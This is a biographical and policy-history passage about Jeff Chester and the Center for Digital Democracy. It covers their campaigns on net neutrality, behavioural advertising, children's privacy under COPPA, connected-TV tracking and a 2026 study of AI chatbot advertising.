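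### *The End of the Internet?* and *Digital Destiny*

Chester returned to cable and telephone companies in *The End of the Internet?*, published in The Nation on 1 February 2006. In an email that Johnson (2006) forwarded to other activists as *Nation/Jeff Chester*, Chester explained that he had read white papers written for network owners by suppliers such as Cisco, and had put copies online for readers to check. The papers described equipment for "deep packet inspection", which examines the data passing through a network and can tell an email from a film. Cisco advised companies to track what each subscriber did and link the results to their billing systems.

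Chester predicted that companies would sell "platinum", "gold" and "silver" subscriptions, charge websites for faster delivery, slow down file sharing and collect vast amounts of data for marketing. AT&T's chairman, Ed Whitacre, had already publicly called it "nuts" for Google or Yahoo! to expect to use his network without paying. Chester supported network neutrality but thought it inadequate, because even a perfectly neutral network could end up being used mainly to sell things.

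Some of this happened quickly, and by 2007 Comcast was interfering with file sharing on BitTorrent. The FCC ordered it to stop in 2008, but a court later ruled that the agency had lacked the authority. Comcast introduced a monthly data limit the same year. In 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection to its network, a charge close to the one Whitacre had in mind.

Chester's prediction about tracking was even more accurate. In 2008 Charter, a cable company, planned to let an advertising firm analyse its customers' browsing, but dropped the plan after members of Congress objected. From 2012 Verizon added a hidden identifying code to its mobile customers' web traffic, and in 2016 it paid a $1.35 million settlement over the practice. Chester also expected Google to make a deal with the network owners eventually. In 2010 Google and Verizon jointly proposed rules that would have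 exempted wireless networks from most net neutrality requirements.

The worst of Chester's predictions did not come true, even after the FCC repealed its strongest neutrality rules in 2017. Network owners did not start charging "for virtually everything we do online" or rationing emails, and candidates did not start paying Comcast to make their advertisements more prominent than those of poorer rivals. Public pressure and the threat of new rules may have restrained the companies, or they may never have expected such charges to be profitable.

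Chester's first book, *Digital Destiny: New Media and the Future of Democracy*, came out in January 2007. In it he attacked Powell's FCC, the lobbyists around it and what he called the "brandwashing" of America. Eggerton's *Jeff Chester Finds His Digital Destiny* reports that he also blamed media consolidation for the press's support of the Iraq war. Bill Moyers held the book up before thousands of people at a media reform conference and told them to make it their Bible. Moyers was not a neutral judge, since his own programme had been one of Tomlinson's targets.

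Other reviewers mostly liked the cause more than the writing. Publishers Weekly's review of *Digital Destiny* (2006) called the case "damning and important" but thought the tone would put off anyone who did not already agree. Cameron McWhirter, in Nieman Reports, thought Chester was "most lucid—and frightening" on tracking, and cited his account of how TiVo, a video recorder people bought to skip advertisements, gathered data on the ones they watched. McWhirter was much less impressed by the remedies. For example, Chester wanted local governments to build broadband networks but did not consider whether those governments might censor them.

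Aaron Delwiche, a media scholar who also ran a marketing agency, wrote in the San Antonio Current that he agreed with the policy proposals in Chester's book, but he complained that Chester divided the world into friends and enemies. He also pointed out that the book gave less than three pages to podcasts, blogs, social networks and YouTube, which was a real weakness in a book about new media.

### The complaint about behavioural advertising

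By then Chester was more concerned with what companies knew about people than with who owned the wires. On 1 November 2006 CDD and the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (U.S. PIRG), a consumer organisation, filed a 50-page complaint with the FTC about behavioural advertising, which is chosen for a person using records of their online activity. In an example the FTC later gave, someone looks up flights to New York on a travel site, then sees an airline's advertisement for New York while reading about baseball on a newspaper's site. Both sites belong to the same advertising network, which has put a cookie, a small identifying file, on the person's computer.

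Advertisers often described such records as anonymous because they contained no names. The groups answered that a company did not need names to know "every move those users make online", according to the press release published by Arizona PIRG. They specifically criticized Microsoft's adCenter, which used data from the company's Hotmail email service to target advertisements. Ed Mierzwinski of U.S. PIRG added that sellers who knew so much about buyers could charge them unfair prices. The groups wanted an investigation, court orders against the worst practices and new legislation. Microsoft's privacy lawyer, Mike Hintze, replied in BetaNews' *FTC Asked to Stop Microsoft's AdCenter* (2006) that the company was very open about its practices.

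Chester told ClickZ that the FTC had a "don't ask, don't tell" policy on interactive advertising. He timed the complaint for hearings the agency had already scheduled for the following week. FTC staff named the complaint among the petitions that asked them to look at the subject again, and they held a two-day meeting on the subject in November 2007. They had good reason to look again, because online advertising sales had grown from $6 billion in 2002 to more than $16.6 billion in 2006.

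The FTC staff responded on 20 December 2007 with voluntary principles. Under these, websites should tell people clearly about tracking and let them refuse it, and companies should get express consent before using sensitive data, such as health information. The principles were weaker than the law on "online profiling" that a majority of FTC commissioners had asked Congress for in 2000. The staff now preferred self-regulation because it could adapt to new business models, although they acknowledged that the industry's existing code had not protected people adequately.

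The groups did better on anonymity. The FTC staff's *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) covered any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular person, computer or device, even without a name, but exempted sites that tracked visitors only for their own advertising.

The industry's main defence was that advertising pays for free services, and the FTC's staff largely accepted it. In *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2007), they wrote that people could read newspapers from around the world because advertisers subsidised them, and warned that if people refused tracking there might be less free material. This is a stronger argument for advertising than for tracking, because a website can put a car advertisement beside an article about cars without knowing anything about the reader's past, and a search engine can respond to the words someone has just typed.

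The dispute therefore depends on how much extra money tracking brings in, and estimates vary widely. The researchers Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2019 that tracking raised a publisher's revenue by only about 4 per cent. Google, which had a financial interest in the answer, reported the same year that large publishers lost about half their revenue when it disabled tracking cookies.

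### Google and DoubleClick

Google announced in April 2007 that it would buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. Google dominated search advertising. DoubleClick supplied the leading software for placing advertisements on other companies' websites and used cookies to track people from site to site. Within days CDD, U.S. PIRG and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to halt the purchase. Their central claim was that Google would be able to track both people's searches and the sites they visited, as quoted in BetaNews' *FTC Asked to Block Google-DoubleClick Merger*.

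The groups wanted DoubleClick to delete cookies and other user identifiers before handing over its records, and wanted Google to publish a plan for meeting recognised privacy standards. Nicole Wong, a Google lawyer, told InternetNews that the complaint was "unsupported by the facts and the law". EPIC had been fighting DoubleClick since 2000, and the case was at least as much EPIC's as Chester's.

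In December EPIC and CDD also asked the FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, to withdraw from the case because her husband was a partner at a law firm that had worked for DoubleClick. She refused. According to eWeek's *Majoras Refuses to Recuse Herself in Google-DoubleClick Review*, three of her colleagues backed her, including Pamela Jones Harbour, who was about to vote against her on the merger.

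The FTC approved the purchase without conditions by four votes to one, the same day its staff issued the advertising principles. In the FTC's *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007), the majority explained that merger law allowed it to protect competition but not privacy as such. It also thought that special privacy rules for one company might distort the market. It found that the two companies were not direct rivals, because Google sold advertising space while DoubleClick sold software for placing advertisements. DoubleClick also faced several strong competitors, one of which Microsoft had just bought. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the decision and said the deal would help new websites earn money from advertising.

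Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, thought the FTC majority had overlooked the importance of the data. In her view, more data would let Google choose advertisements better, which would attract more advertisers and websites and so bring in more data, until no competitor could catch up. She doubted that Google would pay billions for DoubleClick and then not use its data, and suggested that the FTC could have required a temporary barrier between the two companies' data.

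Google kept people's activity on other sites separate from their personal information until the summer of 2016, when it changed its privacy policy so that it could combine the two, as EPIC's *Privacy?* recounts. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the market for the software publishers use to place advertisements, the business it had bought with DoubleClick. The FTC may still have been right about the market in 2007, when DoubleClick had serious rivals, but Harbour's forecast was better.

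## Privacy, children and AI advertising at the Center for Digital Democracy, 2008–2026

The FTC staff's advertising principles covered browsing records that didn't include names, but the principles were voluntary. CDD spent the next few years trying to get such records covered by a binding rule. Children's privacy was the obvious place to start because COPPA let the FTC add to the law's list of what counts as personal information.

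By then, CDD's staff under Chester routinely read the trade magazines, conference talks and sales material in which advertising companies explained their products to customers. They published what they found and, usually with other groups, asked a regulator to act on it. A company that has told advertisers it reaches young children will struggle to convince the FTC that it has no young users. But as with *Web of Deception*, this material is better evidence of what a company wants to do than of what its software can do.

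### Cookies and YouTube

The FTC's first COPPA rule treated a cookie as personal information only if a company linked it to information such as a name or email address. So an advertising network could follow a nine-year-old from one games site to another without asking a parent, as long as it never learned who the child was. The FTC began reviewing the rule in 2010, and the Center for Digital Democracy describes a two-and-a-half-year campaign to strengthen it.

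In December 2012 the FTC decided that persistent identifiers, such as cookies and device numbers, count as personal information by themselves if a company can use them to recognise a child over time and on different sites. It also counted precise location, and photographs and recordings of children, as personal information. A children's site could still use a cookie without a parent's consent to remember a login or match an advertisement to the page, but it needed consent for behavioural advertising. The site also became responsible for advertising networks that collected data through its pages. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented on this point because she thought Congress had not meant to make sites responsible for data they never received.

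CDD's claim that the FTC did all this "for the first time" is right about cookies, but the FTC had maintained that its old rule already covered location data precise enough to reveal a street and town.

The new rule made CDD's best-known complaint possible. On 9 April 2018, CDD, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (later renamed Fairplay) and more than 20 other groups told the FTC that YouTube was tracking children without their parents' consent. Google's terms limited YouTube to people aged 13 and over, but the site carried many nursery rhymes and toy reviews. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State, by far the largest COPPA penalty up to then. The regulators' evidence included a sales pitch in which Google told the toymaker Mattel that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11.

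The FTC imposed a record penalty for the violation that the coalition had reported. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, strangely says that the agency "denied CDD's request", since the coalition had wanted the maximum penalty, the deletion of all data on children and a separate platform for children's channels. CDD did not get everything, however, and it called YouTube's subsequent changes, which included an end to personalised advertisements on children's videos, an "insufficient response". Two of the five FTC commissioners also thought the settlement too lenient. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in the equivalent of the $170 million settlement about every nine hours that year.

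The settlement had a downside for viewers too. Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and two other economists studied about 5,000 leading American channels and found that those making children's videos produced 13 per cent less after the change, while their views fell by 22 per cent. This is better evidence for the industry's claim that tracking pays for free material than the FTC's staff had in 2007. Parents may still think the settlement was worth having somewhat fewer children's videos.

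The same allies complained in May 2020 that TikTok had broken its promise to remove videos made by children under 13. The US government sued TikTok over similar allegations in August 2024. CDD and its partners also asked the FTC in December 2019 to demand information from digital media companies about their treatment of children. A year later, the agency ordered nine companies to explain how they collected and used data.

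### E-scores and Europe

Some of CDD's work in these years concerned adults, including a two-year investigation of e-scores, which companies calculate from online activity and other records to estimate a person's value as a customer. A bank might use one to decide which credit card to advertise to a visitor. Americans can see and correct their credit reports, but they generally have no such right over a marketing score. CDD credits its research with prompting a *New York Times* story in 2012 and work at the FTC. The FTC held a seminar on these scores in 2014, but Congress did not pass a law on them.

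Chester also worked through the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of American and European consumer groups that advises both governments. He was the American co-chair of its digital policy group until January 2019. CDD says it "played a key role helping support" the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that the European Union adopted in 2016. This cautious wording is appropriate because an American nonprofit could offer arguments and allies but had no vote. European officials and legislators negotiated the law for four years amid heavy lobbying from every side.

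### COPPA since 2025

The FTC revised its COPPA rule again in January 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A children's service must now get a parent's separate consent before it gives a child's data to another company, unless the service cannot work without sharing it. The FTC specified that advertising and training AI models do not qualify for that exception. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and the list of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints.

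The FTC could not extend the law to teenagers, because Congress set the age limit in the Act. CDD and Fairplay have therefore supported the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0), which Edward Markey sponsors in the Senate with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Katharina Kopp, CDD's director of policy, welcomed a revised text in February 2024 because it would stop advertisers from using data to target anyone under 17. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 that July with the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers the design of social media, but the House did not vote on the package.

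The Senate tried again and passed COPPA 2.0 without opposition on 5 March 2026, as Senator Markey's office announced in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (2026). Fairplay's *Welcoming Senate Passage of COPPA 2.0* complained that the House kept weakening both bills. On 29 June the House passed its own version by 267 votes to 117 as part of the KIDS Act, a package of more than a dozen measures. Bernard (2026) describes its main provisions in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. Parents would control consent until a child turned 14, after which teenagers would decide for themselves, an option that was not before Congress in 1998. Companies could not use children's or teenagers' data to aim advertisements at them individually, and states could pass stricter laws.

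The House text would also apply where a company "should have known" a user's age, which would make it harder to profit from not asking. Under its terms, nothing in COPPA 2.0 requires age checks, but a company worried about that standard might well check anyway.

The two chambers still had to agree on one text. A Senate committee approved rival legislation on 5 August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* put the number of bills at four and quoted senators who called the House package "toothless". By then, COPPA 2.0 had passed both chambers in different forms but had not become law.

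### Television that watches its viewers

Montgomery joined CDD's full-time staff in July 2018. On 7 October 2024, she and Chester published *How TV Watches Us*, returning to the medium on which they had first campaigned together. *How TV Watches Us* covers connected television, meaning sets and devices that receive programmes over the internet. Many sets use automatic content recognition, software that identifies whatever is on the screen, including a video game, and reports it to the manufacturer.

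Most of the evidence in the Center for Digital Democracy's summary comes from what companies told advertisers. NBCUniversal offered data on more than 200 million adults, with over 3,000 behavioural attributes. Disney claimed to cover 110 million households and 260 million devices. Samsung could tell advertisers which language people watched in. The companies were promoting their services, and one that lists thousands of attributes for a viewer may have guessed many of them wrongly. But the surveillance is well established. In 2017 the manufacturer Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle charges by the FTC and New Jersey that it had collected viewing records from 11 million televisions without their owners' consent.

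Chester and Montgomery also reported that generative AI, which creates text, images or video on request, let marketers make thousands of "hypertargeted variations" of an advertisement for individual viewers. Companies could digitally insert products into a programme and change them for different audiences. They warned that political campaigns could use the same tools to tell different voters different things without anyone else seeing the messages. The industry's material supports the claim that advertisers could buy such tools, but it is much weaker evidence that personalised versions change many votes.

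CDD asked the FTC, the FCC, California's attorney general and the state's privacy agency to investigate. Any results are hard to trace to these requests. California's attorney general settled a privacy case with the streaming service Sling TV for $530,000 in October 2025, but his office had begun examining streaming companies nine months before the report. Texas sued five television manufacturers over automatic content recognition that December.

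### The dismissals at the FTC

Chester had found the FTC more sympathetic under Lina Khan, its chair from 2021 to January 2025. CDD urged the agency to make customer data central to its case against a merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, both of which sold advertisers access to their shoppers. A judge blocked the merger in December 2024, but she based her decision on competition between shops, so it did little to settle the argument about data that Chester had lost over DoubleClick.

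On 18 March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Chester said the next day that the agency had become a "special interest lapdog". He attributed the timing to generative AI, more detailed profiling and new alliances among technology companies, shops and streaming networks, which he said were about to change how Americans shop. He said Trump was rewarding Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok by removing oversight just when they stood to profit most.

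Chester offered no evidence that those companies had asked for the dismissals. His claim that Trump had removed the FTC "as a serious consumer protection agency" was also overstated on children's issues. In September 2025 the Republican-led agency opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots and announced that Disney would pay $10 million for mislabelling children's videos on YouTube, a case that grew out of the 2019 settlement. But his worry about the agency's independence did not depend on how many cases it brought, because a commissioner the president can fire at will has a reason to avoid cases the president dislikes.

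### *The Persuasion Pipeline*

CDD turned fully to AI on 13 August 2026, when it published a study by Kopp. Montgomery reviewed the text and Chester advised on strategy and sources. The Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment paid for part of the project.

In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, Kopp (2026) divides AI advertising into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, creative generation, interaction and measurement. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot about her skin. The company collects her questions and any worries she expresses. Its software profiles her, perhaps only by placing her in a group of people who respond to similar products, and decides whether and when to show her an advertisement. Another program writes the advertisement in language she might use herself, and the chatbot works it into the conversation. The company measures whether she buys anything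 and uses the result to improve its next attempt to persuade her or someone else.

Some of this is already available. In April 2026 the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty launched an AI adviser inside WhatsApp that it wanted to feel "like a text from a friend". The same month Snapchat introduced brand-run chat agents, which appear among a user's contacts with a small grey "Ad" label.

Kopp compared nine companies' AI products and concluded that seven of the companies are confirmed or likely to show advertising in chats, use chats to target advertising elsewhere, or do both. The seven are Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI. TikTok has no separate chatbot, though AI runs its advertising system. Anthropic is the only one of the nine that has committed to staying free of advertising. The count does not mean that seven chatbots show advertisements to children.

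Kopp used Anthropic's Claude to find and summarise sources, draft and revise text, and translate the executive summary into Spanish. She says that the arguments are her own and that she read every source she cites. Her study therefore used a tool made by a company that it compares favourably with competitors on advertising. Readers can check that finding because Anthropic announced its advertising policy in February 2026, though it could change the policy.

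#### The gap in privacy law

Privacy laws mostly give people rights over records, such as a parent's right under COPPA to see what a site has collected. Kopp argues that an AI system does not need such records. It can compare a first-time user's words with patterns learned from millions of other people, estimate how persuadable she is, act on the estimate and discard it. A parent then has nothing to request, and a law that depends on a company knowing a user's age may never apply. California treats stored inferences about a person as personal information, but its new rules on automated decisions do not cover advertising.

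This departs from the cookie debate, in which regulators treated an advertisement matched to the current page as the harmless alternative to tracking. A conversation can reveal far more about a person than the page they are reading. But the gap may be narrower than Kopp suggests. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair advertising whether or not anyone has stored data, and in 1997 its staff told CME that KidsCom's disguised advertisements were deceptive. A chatbot that presents a paid recommendation as friendly advice might break the same law.

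The evidence on children is also thin. Kopp acknowledges that every experiment she found on AI persuasion used adults. Young children are worse than adults at recognising advertising, so the danger is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more a chatbot can sell to a teenager than an ordinary advertisement can.

She makes four proposals to legislators:

- Companies should disclose what their systems are built to maximise, including advertising goals.
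- Lawmakers should ban advertising to children in these systems, or at least personalised advertising, and stop companies from inferring children's emotions in order to sell to them.
- A company's duties should depend on what its system does to minors as a group, whatever it knew about any one of them.
- Companies should keep advertising data out of AI chats and chat data out of advertising, and submit to independent audits, with no exceptions for consent and no safe harbours.

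The last of these would drop two of COPPA's main mechanisms, parental consent and approved industry guidelines. It is closer to the outright ban on collection that CME proposed in 1996.

CDD also supports narrower measures. It signed EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), which backed a bill by Markey that would, among other things, stop companies from training AI models on minors' data except for safety. Kopp calls the bill the strongest federal proposal but notes that it covers only chatbots. Markey had already questioned OpenAI in January about its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, which he called "potentially dangerous" in the letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

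#### What the companies and the industry say

The companies have their own safeguards. OpenAI, which put advertisements into the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026, says that during its test it will not show them to users it predicts are under 18. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising since December 2025, but says it does not do this to users it knows are minors, whose advertisements it selects only by age and location. Google gives parents controls, and Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults. In *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), CDD objects that such promises depend on guessing ages correctly, and that no outsider has audited OpenAI's method.

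The advertising industry prefers voluntary standards. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the main trade body for online advertising, issued a framework in January 2026 that calls for disclosure when AI "materially" affects an advertisement's authenticity. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, whose guidelines had helped to shape COPPA, published a guide to the risks of generative AI for children. A threshold for disclosure makes some sense, since people would soon ignore a label that appeared on every retouched photograph. But a label about how an advertisement was made does not explain why a child is seeing it.

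The technology think tank ITIF, whose donors include large technology companies, warns against hurried laws. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends a signal that identifies child users to services, along with parental controls and lessons in digital literacy. ITIF also wants companies to disclose paid content. CDD agrees but considers disclosure only a minimum.

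Chester's own remarks on AI have stayed close to his older concerns about marketing, personal data, children and the power of a few large companies. In the August 2026 release he described a teenager facing a model "optimizing against her as she types", and said that every exchange taught the system to sell to the next child a little better. He did not take a position in that release or in his statement on the FTC on whether advanced AI might escape human control or how it might affect employment.

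### Critics and funding

InfluenceWatch calls CDD's work "anti-market advocacy" and objects to its demand for ever more regulation. CDD does keep asking for more regulation, and in 2020 it even asked the Food and Drug Administration to ban music in drug commercials during the list of side effects. When California Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that companies pay people for their data, Chester opposed the idea because it would make selling personal data seem normal, and asked for strict limits on collection instead.

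Chester opposed a federal plan to let patients download their medical records and send them to phone apps, because companies would gain "insights" into patients' lives. This position is harder for CDD to defend, since Chester advocates personal control over data and the plan would let people choose to share theirs. The best defense is that federal medical privacy law does not cover most of those apps, so a patient who shared a record once could lose control of it for good.

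InfluenceWatch also misdescribes COPPA, which regulates the collection of minors' data, as a law on their access to online content. Chester's 2024 call for a "competitive, diverse and equitable marketplace" in television suggests that he is not against markets, though he wants the government to set far more of their terms than InfluenceWatch would accept.

CDD's income has come largely from foundations. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, paid for CDD's 2020 report on how online grocers advertised to people who used food stamps. InfluenceWatch notes that Chester made small political donations in the 2020 election, including to Markey. Markey praised *The Persuasion Pipeline* in CDD's press release, but he and Chester have been allies since the 1990s, so his praise is not independent evidence of the study's quality.

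The most serious question about CDD's money concerns a cy pres award, which is class-action settlement money given to nonprofits when paying each class member is judged impractical. Between 2007 and 2010, Google's Street View cars collected data from unencrypted home wireless networks while photographing streets. Google later agreed to a $13 million settlement, which went to privacy organisations after lawyers' fees and other costs. According to InfluenceWatch, CDD was one of the beneficiaries, and it sued Google in 2019 alongside the American Civil Liberties Union.

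Court records contradict the claim about the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation* (2021) lists eighteen individuals and no organisation as plaintiffs. The case was almost ten years old when the parties settled. CDD received money from the case but did not bring it.

InfluenceWatch's complaint about who got the money is better founded. Justia's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2021) reports that nine internet privacy groups, the named plaintiffs and their lawyers were paid, while the other members of the class got nothing. David Lowery, a class member, appealed. Defenders of the arrangement argued that nobody could easily identify the millions of people whose networks Google had recorded, and that $13 million would have come to very little each. The appeals court upheld the settlement in December 2021, but Judge Bridget Bade, who wrote the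 opinion, wrote separately that she had doubts about giving such money to groups that had suffered no injury.

There is no sign that CDD went easy on Google, although an award like this could also give a privacy group a reason to go easy on the company that paid it. CDD publicly attacked Google's changes to YouTube as inadequate while the Street View settlement still needed a judge's approval.
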